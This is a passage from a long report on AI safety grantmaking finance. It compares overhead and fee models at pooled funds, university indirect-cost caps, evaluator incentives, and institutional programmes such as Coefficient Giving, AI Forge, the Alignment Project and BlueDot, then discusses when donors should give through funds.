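| Indirect costs, as a share of direct costs | Left for the work from a $100,000 grant | Goes to indirect costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90,909 | $9,091 |
| 15% | $86,957 | $13,043 |
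| 50% | $66,667 | $33,333 |

The charges also accumulate. If a funder spends $100,000 at Lightcone Commons on a project whose sponsor has NOPI's rates, the project gets $85,364. If the money goes to a university that charges overhead at 50 percent of direct costs, $63,492 is left for those costs. The platform takes less than $5,000 and the university almost $32,000. A donor who compares funds only by their fees therefore overlooks larger charges.

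Applicants who know about a charge can request a larger grant to cover it. A researcher who needs $100,000 and has a sponsor that keeps 10 percent can ask for $111,111. The donor still pays the charge, but as part of the grant instead of as a visible fee. Indirect costs also pay for things researchers use. A university researcher gets an office, a library and a personnel department, whereas an independent researcher with a grant of the same size has to pay for a desk and an accountant or do without.

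### University rates and the 15 percent cap

US universities negotiate their indirect-cost rates with the federal government. The rate covers buildings, libraries, administration and compliance with research rules, and is often above 50 percent at large research universities. Indirect costs usually take up a smaller share of a grant than the table suggests, because universities don't apply the rate to some direct costs, including major equipment and tuition.

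Private funders tend to pay less overhead. The Gates Foundation, for example, has capped it at 10 percent for American universities. In AI safety, the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports new technologies, set the same cap in a call for projects that closed in October 2026. Its grants were typically $30,000 to $100,000.

A cap on indirect costs limits what the funder pays without changing what the recipient spends. If a university's indirect costs are 50 percent of its direct costs and it accepts a $100,000 grant with a 10 percent cap, the grant pays for $90,909 of research and $9,091 of the $45,455 in indirect costs that come with it. The university has to find the other $36,364 elsewhere or persuade the funder to accept some of the costs as direct. The real shortfall may be smaller, because the negotiated rate is an average across the university, and a theorist with a laptop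 adds much less to its costs than a biology laboratory does.

In February 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, announced that it would pay 15 percent for indirect costs on every grant instead of the negotiated rates. It expected to save more than $4 billion a year, and pointed out that many foundations paid 15 percent or less. Universities replied that foundations could pay so little only because federal grants were already supporting the buildings and staff, and that foundations often treat items as direct costs that federal rules count as indirect. Universities, medical schools and 22 states sued. A federal judge blocked the cap, and an appeals court upheld the decision in January 2026 because Congress had barred NIH from changing how it paid the negotiated rates. Other federal agencies tried similar caps in 2025, and judges blocked those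 too.

The universities' reply matters to AI safety donors because it means that the low overhead rate a foundation pays on a university grant may depend on another funder paying a higher one. A small non-profit has no federal grants or tuition income to cover the gap. If every funder pays it 10 percent for overhead and its real overhead is 25 percent, it loses money on each project. General support avoids this problem because the organisation can spend the money on rent or research.

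### Three ways to pay the grantmakers

The ARM Fund promises on its *About* page to grant 100 percent of each donation, less payment fees, and to raise money separately for its overhead, which includes its grantmakers' wages. The promise is simple for donors, but the fund needs other supporters who are willing to pay for salaries. It gives no figure for its overhead, so donors cannot compare its cost with a percentage fee.

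Lightcone Commons and Manifund charge a percentage fee. Manifund considered raising its running costs separately but decided that a fee would be a better measure of the value of its work. It believes it should stop if donors do not think that running the site and managing regrantors is worth 5 percent. The fee would have raised about $350,000 in the first ten months of 2026 if Manifund had charged the full rate on all $7.05 million that passed through the platform. The fee has to cover about two full-time staff and the website.

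CEA paid all of EA Funds' costs until the end of 2020, when EA Funds became independent and had to raise its own money. Open Philanthropy, a large donor now called Coefficient Giving, then paid much of the cost. It recommended $573,000 for operating expenses, mainly the salaries of staff who worked on technology and grant logistics. This grant appears to date from November 2022, since Open Philanthropy's *EA Funds Operating Expenses (2025)* (2025) refers to earlier support in that month. That page covers two further grants totalling $602,000, again mostly for salaries. Good Ventures' *EA Funds — Operating Expenses (2025)* (2025) gives the award date as January 2025.

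When a large donor covers a fund's operating costs, small donors' money can go entirely to grants and the fund doesn't have to spend time raising money for salaries. But the fund comes to depend on that donor. In August 2023 EA Funds announced a plan to become more visibly independent of Open Philanthropy, which had been covering its entire operations budget. When a reader asked who would pay instead, Parikh was not sure, but mentioned separate fundraising, a charge on each fund, or a few private donors as possibilities. Less than 18 months later Open Philanthropy awarded the $602,000.

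By April 2025 EA Funds had found some other money for running costs, mostly for its Animal Welfare Fund, but it still expected Open Philanthropy to support its operations through CEA. Open Philanthropy may therefore be helping to pay Lundin's salary. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) lists the loss of a major donor as a risk because most of the funding for the foundation, EA Funds' former British host, came from Open Philanthropy. In the year to June 2025 the foundation spent £28.9 million on grants and other work, excluding a property write-down, and its free reserves were £62,563.

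A fund can accept a large donor's support and still limit its dependence on that donor. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, caps support from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures at 20 percent of its operating expenses (GiveWell 2017). EA Funds could not have followed that rule without several other backers.

### Does 100 percent of a gift go to projects?

The ARM Fund's promise can be true in an accounting sense. If donors give $1 million for grants and a separate backer gives $40,000 for salaries, the fund can grant the full $1 million. But the donors and the backer together have given $1.04 million, so about 96 percent of the total reached projects. The fund would get the same result by pooling all $1.04 million and deducting its costs.

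The promise means more if the backer would not otherwise have spent the $40,000 on anything similar. A backer might, for instance, enjoy paying for a well-run office but have no interest in funding research. Open Philanthropy, however, paid EA Funds' costs from its programme for building up work on global catastrophic risks, which also makes grants for training and new organisations. It could have given the money it spent on EA Funds' salaries to much the same people as the Long-Term Future Fund supported. In 2023, one of that fund's managers called the separation a technicality, because one dollar can take the place of another, and wanted to drop the commitment for the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund.

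An extra donation also tends to create extra costs. Parikh explained in 2023 that nearly all of EA Funds' variable costs came from making grants, so operating costs would rise and fall with the amount granted. If the engineer's $1,000 lets the fund make more grants, investigating and processing them will eventually cost perhaps $30 or $40 more. Unless someone pays for that, the existing staff must spend less time on each application.

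The ARM Fund warns donors that their gifts are likely to free up money at the Long-Term Future Fund, which had some of the same applicants and also supported work on subjects such as biosecurity. That particular effect ended when the Long-Term Future Fund closed.

The ARM Fund put about $2 million into the first Lightcone Commons round. The standard 5 percent fee, charged on top, would come to $100,000. *Closing the LTFF, spending down funds, and a new AI fund* (Parikh, 2026) says that Lightcone waived its fees for the Long-Term Future Fund, but does not mention a waiver for the ARM Fund. If the ARM Fund paid the usual rate, it would have had to use its overhead budget to keep its promise. The *AI Risk Mitigation Fund* page on Every.org lists the ARM Fund as hosted at Lightcone Infrastructure, so the platform's 3 percent would have moved between two of Lightcone's own projects, and the other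 2 percent would have gone to the evaluators.

Even a fund that covers all its own costs from other sources has no control over how its grantees spend the money. A donor could give $1,000 to a fund that charges no fee, and the fund could grant it to a university that spends a third of it on indirect costs. The fund could accurately say that 100 percent of the donation goes to grants, but not that all of it goes to research.

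### What does a percentage fee reward?

A platform that charges a percentage fee earns more from large grants than small ones, even when they take the same work. *Effective Altruism Funds Project Updates* (2019) gives CEA's estimate of its cost per grant as about $750, based on roughly $90,000 of staff costs. Habryka had guessed $2,000 a few months earlier, then lowered the figure to about $1,000 after seeing CEA handle more grants than expected. These estimates were rough and are probably too low for today. If a grant costs $750 to process, a 5 percent fee covers that cost only when the grant is at least $15,000. The fee raises $375, half the cost, on a $7,500 grant for a career change, and $15,000 on a $300,000 grant.

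A platform that depends on its fee therefore has a reason to look for large grants and use the profit to cover its losses on small ones. It may accept those losses because small grants are part of its purpose, as Manifund evidently does. But the fee still gives it an incentive to avoid small grants, which pooled funds are supposed to be good at. A fixed charge for each grant would match the costs better, though $750 would be a lot for someone who needs $2,000.

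Evaluators at Lightcone Commons face a similar incentive. An evaluator's 2 percent comes to $20,000 on $1 million directed and $200,000 on $10 million. If the first round reaches $45 million and all of it goes through evaluators at the full rate, the 15 evaluators will share $900,000, or $60,000 each on average. They earn more by attracting funders, so an evaluator who honestly advises a funder to wait a year, or admits that the best remaining projects are weak, earns less.

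Paying evaluators also has advantages. Good evaluators usually have other well-paid or important work, and the fee gives them a reason to spend 100 hours on a round instead of 30. An evaluator earns the same whether a dollar goes to a friend's project or a stranger's. Funders can also see the evaluator's reasoning and take their money elsewhere, although they can judge how persuasive an evaluator is more easily than how well the grants worked.

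Investment funds deal with part of this problem by taking a share of the profits. Grantmakers can't do that, because nobody can put a reliable price on a catastrophe that a research project helped to avoid. The simplest alternative is a flat payment, such as the $20,000 that the 2023 Lightspeed Grants round paid each of its five evaluators, regardless of how much money they directed. Flat pay removes the reason to chase funders, but it also removes the financial reason to do more than the minimum.

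Evaluators can feel pressure to do more of this work even without a fee, and a fee adds a personal reward. Mowshowitz observes that the sums an evaluator allocates could rival their lifetime earnings, and finds that the work could become a continuous job of studying organisations and trying to steer more funding. He responds by continuing to write, because he thinks his judgement is useful only as long as he concentrates on understanding things.

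The people involved recognise the conflict. Habryka was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund when it decided to spend up to three quarters of its remaining $3.7 million mainly through Lightcone Commons, which he runs. At the full rate, the fees on $2.8 million would have been $140,000. Lightcone waived them so that the managers would not appear to be sending donors' money to a colleague's platform to earn it the fee. The waiver solved the problem in this case, but other evaluators and advisers will face the same conflict whenever they recommend the platform to a funder.

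### Is low overhead a good sign?

EA Funds was very cheap to run by the usual standards. In 2022 it spent roughly $700,000 on overhead and distributed more than $30 million, so overhead was below 2.5 percent of the money distributed. Some of that money went through a global health fund that needed hardly any work. But even if the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund had caused all the overhead, it would have been under 4 percent of what those two funds distributed.

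The cost ratio depends on whether one divides by the money raised or the money granted. In 2023 a reader compared the $700,000 with the $2.4 million that EA Funds then seemed likely to raise, a ratio of 29 percent. Parikh replied that the costs covered all four funds and scaled with the amount granted, and that much of the money came from institutions and so did not appear in the public donation figures. The reply was reasonable, but it also means that a fund can look efficient simply because one large donor has given it a lot of money to pass on.

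Cheap labour also kept the figure down. For example, committee members who worked at Open Philanthropy served without pay. They could have spent those hours on other useful work, but EA Funds' budget did not account for this.

The manager who had called the separate overhead money a technicality thought that grantmaking programmes in effective altruism spent too little on their own operations. On this view, donors would do more good if a larger share of their money went to choosing grants, running the process and checking results. Giving What We Can takes a similar position on charities generally. On its page for EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, it says that judging a charity by its administrative costs is part of the "overhead myth", and it looks instead at how well the work succeeds.

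Suppose a fund with $10 million doubles its overhead from 4 to 8 percent by hiring more staff. It now has $9.2 million to grant instead of $9.6 million, so each dollar granted must do about 4.3 percent more good for the fund to break even. If most grants achieve little and a few achieve a great deal, finding one more outstanding project could make up for the extra overhead many times over. But the fund has no good way to tell whether the extra staff improved its choices by 4 percent or not at all. It could therefore use this argument to justify almost any budget unless it also shows results.

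Lightspeed Grants distributed about $10 million in 2023 but underpaid for the grantmaking itself, which made it hard to sustain. Its five evaluators received $100,000 in total, and the round took about eight months of Lightcone staff time, much of it Habryka's. Habryka drew no salary but valued that time at about $700,000 a year to Lightcone. At that rate, the eight months would have been worth about $470,000 if they had all been Habryka's. Habryka concluded that Lightcone could not keep running rounds without roughly $500,000 a year, or 5 percent of what the 2023 round gave away.

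Nobody provided the money to keep Lightspeed going. Donors who would put $10 million into grants were apparently unwilling to add $500,000 to run the programme. Asked later why it had not returned, Habryka named funding as one of the main obstacles and said that work on coordinating funders did not seem to pay well. A lawsuit by FTX also made it harder to handle millions of dollars.

Lightcone Commons charges a 5 percent fee, the same share that Lightspeed would have needed but did not include in its price. On a $45 million round, the platform's share alone would be $1.35 million at the full rate. Software and screening costs do not rise in proportion to the size of the round, so there should be room for the discounts that Habryka offers large funders. The fee is more likely to fall short in a small round, which still requires most of the same work.

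The Transformative AI Fund faces that risk and has no published fee. EA Funds argues that shared systems for checks and payments make each further grant fairly cheap, while someone giving alone bears almost the full overhead every time. But full-time staff are a fixed cost, so the overhead rate depends on how much the fund grants. If the team cost $400,000 a year, that would be 10 percent of the $4 million that Manifund expects the fund to grant in 2026, or 2 percent of $20 million if the fund grew that large. The launch announcement does not say whether the fund's quarterly reports will include the team's cost or who pays it.

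## How do institutional grant programmes differ from pooled funds?

In November 2026 the Transformative AI Fund had one full-time employee, while Coefficient Giving had about 75 people working on AI safety. According to Manifund, the two Coefficient funds that cover AI made 232 grants totalling $409 million in 2025. An institution of that size can decide what work it wants and then look for people to do it, while the Transformative AI Fund mostly waits for people to propose ideas. Institutions often start with a call for proposals, a public notice that describes the work they want to fund and invites applications.

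### Writing the call

The funder does much of the selection before anyone applies, by deciding what to ask for. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical safety research with a budget of roughly $40 million, listed 21 research areas that staff had drawn up with technical advisers. They marked eight as favourites and warned that proposals in three others would face a high bar. One of those three was entirely new approaches to making superintelligent systems safe, so a researcher with an unusual idea needed a stronger case than one proposing another experiment on a favourite topic. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators already knew.

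AI Forge, a US government programme, took its research topics partly from industry. DARPA, the US military's research agency, identified the main problems at a workshop with eight leading AI companies. DARPA and its partner, the National Science Foundation (NSF), then published a report setting out 15 research challenges. They cover interpretability (understanding why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping it reliable) and adversarial robustness (making it hard to attack). Before inviting proposals, DARPA asked universities what they could contribute and received nearly 130 replies, according to its *AI Forge* page.

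Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, issued three calls in 2026, on trustworthy AI, interpretability, and the safety of systems in which many AI agents interact. It ran the multi-agent call with Google DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA and two other funders, who together offered up to $10 million. The companies' AI Safety Fund had earlier asked for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content.

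Reading proposals takes a lot of staff time. Coefficient Giving closed its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance in January 2026 so that its staff could spend more time finding gaps in the field themselves. That September, it opened *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders that lists initiatives Coefficient would like to exist and offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million to people who could build them.

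### Who may apply

Coefficient's governance call was open to anyone in any country, though it preferred researchers who worked with an established institution. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association that runs the AI Safety Fund, lists the fund's latest 11 grantees, which include the California Institute of Technology, the non-profit FAR AI and a limited liability company called Nemesys Insights. Schmidt Sciences concentrates on academic research.

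AI Forge has much stricter rules. Only US universities and military academies can apply. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident and must spend at least 20 percent of their time on the project. Other foreign nationals can join the team, but they need approval before the team presents its idea. Each university may submit one abstract per call. If it submits two, AI Forge evaluates only the first one that meets the rules.

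That limit keeps the workload manageable, since the 129 participating institutions can send at most 129 abstracts. But a university with several strong AI groups has to choose one of them first, and its administration must endorse the choice. A junior researcher can lose to a better-known colleague at that stage, before any government reviewer has read the idea and without anyone outside the university knowing.

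### Review and approval

Coefficient first asks applicants for a little information, then for more if it is interested. The 2025 technical call began with a 300-word expression of interest, which staff aimed to answer within two weeks. For the governance call, the first form took up to an hour and the full proposal another two to six hours. Staff aimed to reply to each submission within three weeks. Successful applicants then went on to an investigation.

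According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, an investigator first talks to the potential grantee and writes a short case for senior colleagues, who decide whether the idea deserves more work. Applicants who responded to a call for applications often skip this step. The investigator then spends one to three months on the details, which takes about 20 hours of the grantee's time. At the end, the investigator writes a longer case, which managers usually accept or reject within two weeks.

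On the Long-Term Future Fund's committee, colleagues of equal rank scored applications and averaged the results. At Coefficient, one person builds the case for a grant and more senior people can refuse it. Some senior staff also have a small budget for "discretionary" grants that skip the normal approval. Under an older policy at Open Philanthropy, up to 10 percent of a programme officer's grants could be discretionary. Up to 40 percent could be grants that Holden Karnofsky, then its head, and Cari Tuna, its main donor, were not convinced by but could imagine supporting if they knew more. The donor's opinion therefore limited the portfolio even when the donor never saw a particular application.

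Coefficient Giving requires its investigators to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could affect a grant because, it says, investigators are often close to the people they fund. The Long-Term Future Fund had the same problem. A large team can handle this more easily because it is more likely to have someone else who can judge the application.

The government programmes rely more on panels. AI Forge's Governing Council picks the best abstracts, hears those teams present their projects at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, selects projects for the Alignment Project, its fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, the fund's expert advisory board includes the computer scientists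 Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter. The Frontier Model Forum chose its 11 projects from more than 100 proposals, but its announcement doesn't name the reviewers or give the criteria.

### Contract, payment and reporting

Coefficient Giving usually recommends grants to other bodies that hold the money, so a grant its managers have approved must still pass legal checks. Its *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions* lists these bodies as the Good Ventures Foundation, donor-advised funds at two large US charities, an Action Fund and other affiliates. Having several funders lets Coefficient legally support individuals, companies and lobbying groups, any of which a single donor-advised fund might be unable to support. More than 99.5 percent of the grants it conditionally approves are eventually paid.

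In 2024 the median time from approval to payment was 22 days for individuals and for US non-profits other than universities. It was 40 days for foreign non-profits, 50 for US universities and 76 for foreign universities. The investigation and the managers' decision add to this, so a typical US non-profit would wait two to four months from the start of an investigation to payment, and a foreign university four to six.

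For AI Forge, the non-profit Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. The first awards were limited to $1.5 million, including overhead and salaries, and each project lasts 12 months. The university needs approval to change the team after the award, and is expected to release its results under a permissive open-source licence. At the end of the project, the team demonstrates its results to the Governing Council.

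Coefficient asks for much less reporting. By default it requires no written reports, though the law obliges it or its partners to collect reports from individuals, companies, certain foreign organisations and groups that lobby. For most grants, the investigator checks progress by phone or with a short form, often every six months. A grantee that hopes for a renewal has a good reason to answer, and perhaps to answer candidly, because the renewal investigation will look at what it did with the first grant.

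### The programmes side by side

The tables compare five institutional programmes with two pooled funds. The Astralis figures come from Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. The call closed in October 2026. Manifund supplied the figures for Schmidt Sciences and the Transformative AI Fund's response time.

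| Programme | Source of money | Who decides | Grant size | To whom the grantmaker answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | Investigator, then senior staff | $1.8M on average in 2025 | Its leadership and main donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | Staff, with an advisory board | About $370,000 on average in 2025 | The Schmidts |
| AI Safety Fund | Four AI companies, three foundations and Jaan Tallinn | Frontier Model Forum | About $450,000 on average in the latest group | The Forum and its member companies |
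| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and philanthropists | UK AI Security Institute | £50,000 to £1M | UK ministers |
| AI Forge | US government agencies | Governing Council | About $1.5M | DARPA, NSF and other agencies |
| Astralis (pooled) | More than a dozen donors | Its staff | Mostly $100,000 to $2M | Its boards and donors |
| Transformative AI Fund (pooled) | Public donations and a seed grant | Its staff | Mostly below $150,000 | CEA and its donors |

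| Programme | Who can receive money | Unsolicited applications | Time to decision | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Almost anyone | Some, mainly through open calls | 1–3 months of investigation, then 1–2 weeks | No written report by default |
| Schmidt Sciences | Mainly academics | Only through calls | No results announced 5 months after two deadlines | Not given |
| AI Safety Fund | Universities, non-profits and companies | Only through calls | About a year from call to announcement | Not given |
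| Alignment Project | Projects in 8 countries so far | Only in funding rounds | About half a year from launch to first grants | Not given |
| AI Forge | US universities | One abstract per university per call | Not given | Demonstration of results |
| Astralis (pooled) | Researchers, writers, founders and organisers | Only through calls | Up to 8 weeks | Not given |
| Transformative AI Fund (pooled) | Individuals and organisations | Yes, at any time | 6–8 weeks, now longer | Not given |

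The times are not directly comparable because Coefficient's and the two pooled funds' are what they tell applicants to normally expect, while the others are intervals between public announcements. Some applicants may have heard earlier. Schmidt Sciences had promised decisions on its first two 2026 calls by the end of summer, but had announced no winners by November. Michael Belinsky, who led its AI safety work, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July and Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor, which may have contributed to the delay.

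### Why large institutions seldom grant $25,000

Coefficient told applicants to its governance call that projects costing less than $200,000 a year should ideally go to other funders first, though they could still apply if those funders had turned them down. The page gives no reason, but the main one is probably staff time.

Suppose each of Coefficient's 75 AI safety staff costs $200,000 a year, including their office and equipment. Staff would then cost $15 million a year, or about $65,000 for each of the 232 grants it made in 2025. That is under 4 percent of the average grant, but more than two and a half times a $25,000 grant. Counting only the 43 people on its AI grantmaking teams reduces the figure to $37,000, which is still too much to spend on making a $25,000 grant.

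These averages exaggerate the cost of a small grant, because staff spend longer on large ones and also do work that leads to no grant. Suppose a simple grant takes 30 hours of staff time. At $100 an hour, or $200,000 a year, that time costs $3,000, which is 12 percent of a $25,000 grant and 0.3 percent of a $1 million grant. The institution might accept 12 percent for an excellent project, but its staff could not handle the volume if every grant were that small. Giving away $409 million in $25,000 grants would take 16,360 grants and about 490,000 hours, a year's work for 245 people.

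Applicants lose time as well. If a grantee spends the usual 20 hours on an investigation and values that time at $50 an hour, the process costs $1,000, or 4 percent of a $25,000 grant. The many rejected applicants also spend some of that time.

Large institutions can still make small grants when they use a shorter process, but doing so routinely is difficult. Coefficient has made a grant as small as $12,000. A programme like AI Forge could hardly make one that small, because five-page abstracts, a national pitch day and a negotiated subcontract would cost too much for a grant of that size.

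### Handing small grants to BlueDot

For years Coefficient Giving had one large exception, a programme that paid individuals to study or change careers. The programme, *Career development and transition funding*, asked applicants for a 250-word proposal, a 250-word personal statement and a few supporting documents, and staff aimed to decide within six weeks. In May 2026 Coefficient began evaluating applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, but kept the final decision. On 4 September it moved the programme to BlueDot, with a grant to support it.

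By 1 November BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all of them in 2026. That was more than five times as many as Coefficient's AI funds made in 2025, with about 2 percent of the money. The average grant was roughly $7,200, but this combines two programmes with very different grant sizes. By late November, *Rapid Grants* had made 1,362 grants worth $4.3 million, about $3,200 each. *Career Transition Grants* had given $5.3 million to 84 people, about $63,000 each. BlueDot's *Grants* page lists another $2.3 million in 30 grants to journalists, writers and new organisations.

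Assessing Rapid Grants costs little because BlueDot asks little of applicants. The form takes about 15 minutes, and applicants hear back in five days on average. When the maximum was $10,000 (it is now $20,000), BlueDot planned only an occasional quick call for requests above $5,000, according to *We've given out USD50,000 in rapid grants*. It pays in one lump sum and asks grantees for a short report within 60 days of finishing. At CEA's old estimate of $750 per grant, processing would have cost almost a quarter as much as the grants, so BlueDot presumably does it for much less.

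BlueDot also knows many of its applicants. It tells applicants that they are more likely to succeed if they have taken or taught one of its courses, or are active in the AI safety or biosecurity community. Course records and personal contact can replace some of the checks on applicants. The disadvantage, as at the Long-Term Future Fund, is that people the grantmakers already know get money more easily.

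BlueDot approved about six grants per working day in the first ten months of 2026. Manifund counts one full-time equivalent working on BlueDot's grants, which would allow 80 minutes per approval if rejections took no time. More of BlueDot's staff probably help, as it had 18 to 20 people by then, but most of these decisions must still rest on a quick judgement. That is a sensible way to award a $3,000 grant, provided that some of the projects turn out well and few do harm.

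BlueDot vets its career grants more closely. It reviews samples of the applicant's work, may contact a referee, and interviews serious candidates, all in about two weeks. Recipients send weekly updates and a final report, so someone with $63,000 from BlueDot reports more often than most organisations with $1 million from Coefficient. BlueDot wants to help recipients change a plan that is failing, and someone who has just left a job has no manager or board to notice the problem.

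The handover also changed who can get money. Coefficient's programme paid for degrees and accepted applicants from any country. BlueDot generally does not fund master's degrees or PhDs, which it considers an indirect route for most people, and it cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including India and China. Coefficient presents Alexandra Souly as one of its successes. She was a software engineer who took a BlueDot course, then used a Coefficient grant for a master's degree at University College London and later joined the UK AI Security Institute. BlueDot would now have to make an exception to fund the same degree.

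Coefficient has therefore handed BlueDot some of the decisions about whom to fund, as well as the administration. It still has influence as a funder, because its three-year grant of $25.6 million makes up more than a third of the $71 million BlueDot has raised in total. But if BlueDot rejects an applicant, Coefficient can fund that applicant only by going back to making small grants itself. Its relationship with BlueDot resembles that between a donor and a regrantor, except that the regrantor is an organisation and the budget is in the millions.

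### Institutions that pool money

The Alignment Project is arguably the best example of a programme that is both a pooled fund and an institutional programme. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the programme's total funding at more than £27 million in February 2026, when its first grants went to 60 projects. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth. The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, Canadian and Australian public bodies, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which is itself a pooled fund.

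In Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI said that its money would pay for more of the projects the institute had already vetted, without influencing the selection. If so, OpenAI has no more say over grants than the engineer who gives $1,000 to the Transformative AI Fund, though it has a conflict of interest because it is paying for research on its own kind of product. The Alignment Project meets the definition of a pooled fund. It is also institutional, because a government department runs it for purposes the government chose and could continue it on a smaller budget if the other donors left, whereas the Transformative AI Fund would have to close without its donors.

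The AI Safety Fund also pools money, and its history shows that a fund can become less independent of its donors even when the money stays the same. The Meridian Institute, which first ran the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing down. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The four AI companies that gave to the fund also founded the Forum. In effect, some of the donors now choose the grants through their own association, which makes the fund more like a company programme. The fund plans to spend its remaining money on narrowly defined research projects.

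Ten US foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Packard, pool their money in Humanity AI and agreed on a common list of grantees. Cummings (2026) describes the fund's first announcement, made in May 2026, in *Humanity AI's $18M Pooled Fund Just Reshaped AI Philanthropy*, a post on the blog of a company that sells grant-writing software. Cummings says that $8 million went to twelve organisations in grants of $500,000, but twelve such grants would total only $6 million. The figures would add up if ten organisations got $500,000 each and the other two shared a separate $3 million project on AI and public libraries. The remaining $10 million was for an open call planned for that summer.

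The grantees mostly work on civil liberties, journalism, workers' rights and AI policy, and none is a centre for technical safety research. Ten foundations with different interests may find it easier to agree on public oversight of AI than on which experiments could prevent a catastrophe. Pooling also gives applicants fewer chances. Cummings points out that a proposal ten funders would once have read separately may now be read only once, so one rejection has the same effect as ten. Each foundation can still make its own AI grants, so applicants lose those separate chances entirely only if all the foundations stop doing so.

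Humanity AI fits the definition of a pooled fund less well than the Alignment Project does. Its donors have combined their money, but they seem to have chosen the grantees together, and any one of them may have had to accept grantees it would not have picked. This makes it closer to a joint programme of ten institutions than to a fund whose donors trust a manager to choose.

Coefficient, an institutional grantmaker, is moving towards pooling. By the time its governance call closed, more than 20 other philanthropists had asked to hear about grants it recommended. In October 2026 it appointed Joe Huston to oversee its work advising such donors. Their contributions would have to grow a great deal to change how Coefficient works. A hundred donors each giving its minimum of $250,000 a year would add $25 million, 2.5 percent of the $1 billion it planned to allocate in 2026. Forbes India's *Change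 agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at about $11 billion, with roughly another $10 billion already in Good Ventures.

### Which differences survive?

Pooled funds and institutional grant programmes don't differ consistently in number of donors, openness to applications or grant size. Governments and foundations also pool money. The Transformative AI Fund takes applications all year, but Astralis, like Schmidt Sciences, considers them only when it issues a call. Grant size depends more on how much staff time each grant takes than on where the money came from. Longview's public pooled fund averaged about $250,000 per grant, while BlueDot, which is backed by one large institution, gives people $3,000 to run a project or travel to a conference.

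Donors to pooled funds have less control than those who fund institutional programmes. Tuna and Moskovitz can change what Coefficient funds, and a minister can redirect the Alignment Project. Someone who gives to a pooled fund normally chooses it for its stated aims and can then only keep giving or stop. One small donor stopping has no noticeable effect, but if many stop at once, they can force the managers to raise the bar for grants, as happened at the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023.

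Institutions can also promise money further ahead. Coefficient could commit to funding BlueDot for three years because its main donors had already set aside billions. The Transformative AI Fund started with about $1 million and has to raise the rest, so promising a researcher three years of salary would be risky. But an institution's plans can change just as suddenly for applicants as a pooled fund's. Within nine months, Coefficient closed its governance call and gave away its career programme, although it had more money to spend than ever. Anyone preparing an application for either would have had to look for another funder.

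## When does a donor do better with a fund than by giving directly?

The engineer with $1,000 could give it directly to a research group instead of the Transformative AI Fund. When EA Funds launched the fund, it argued that most individual donors would achieve more by giving through a fund. It said that fund staff hear about projects that outsiders miss, know the field better, and can check and pay a grantee more cheaply. It conceded that some well-informed, well-connected donors may find better grants than a fund would. EA Funds was asking for donations in the same announcement, so its reasons need testing.

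### Do funds have the advantages they advertise?

A donor working alone mostly hears about organisations with communications staff and many contacts, and EA Funds thinks these need more money least. But finding projects has become easier. Manifund publishes proposals, and SFF lists organisations that could use more than it gave them. A commenter under *A case for donating to AI risk reduction*, an EA Forum guide for individual donors, recommended the Nonlinear Network, where donors can sort projects by type and read experts' opinions.

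But a listing may not show whether a gift is needed. Longview Philanthropy's *Should you donate through funds* points out that many individual donors don't know how much cash an organisation has, how fast it is spending it, or who else is likely to pay. The historian Yuval Harari, for example, recommended the AI Futures Project as one of three charities in a handout for people working in AI, which Bruce posted on the EA Forum. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, also thought highly of the project, but reported that it needed no money at the time because private donors and SFF had already funded it. Advice like this goes out of date whenever a large grant arrives, and fund staff are better placed than individual donors to notice.

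The claim to expertise is harder to check, because the Transformative AI Fund's team is new. Parikh explained in *Closing the LTFF* that the new fund has a different name because the old fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Giving What We Can, which assesses funds on donors' behalf, will not carry over its endorsement. It hopes to evaluate the new fund in early 2027, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Donors can reasonably assume that full-time staff know more than they do, but have no independent evidence yet that this team chooses better grants than they would.

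A fund's cheaper administration helps a donor who would otherwise have to pay a researcher abroad, but it saves little for the many donors who would otherwise give by card to a registered charity, which takes a few minutes.

Longview adds that funds help donors coordinate. Several donors may like a project but hold back to see whether someone else will pay, leaving it short of money they all think it should have. A fund can fill the gap on time. One commenter doubted that small donors had this problem, presumably because other donors don't hold back to see whether someone will give $500.

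Another reader found Longview's post off-putting because it seemed to use a general question to promote Longview's own funds. The post did recommend Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund to the public. Less than a year later, Longview was closing that fund. In *Emerging Challenges Fund*, Longview Philanthropy explained that a public fund needs sustained attention and that its own strength is advising major donors.

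*A Donor's Biggest Decision* (2026), by an anonymous donor with no fund to promote, argues for delegating. The donor, whose gifts have ranged from tiny sums to millions of dollars, thinks anyone with serious money at stake would be irresponsible to choose their own charities, just as they would be to pick their own shares. Bad philanthropists don't feel the effects of their mistakes, so they can go on for years without improving.

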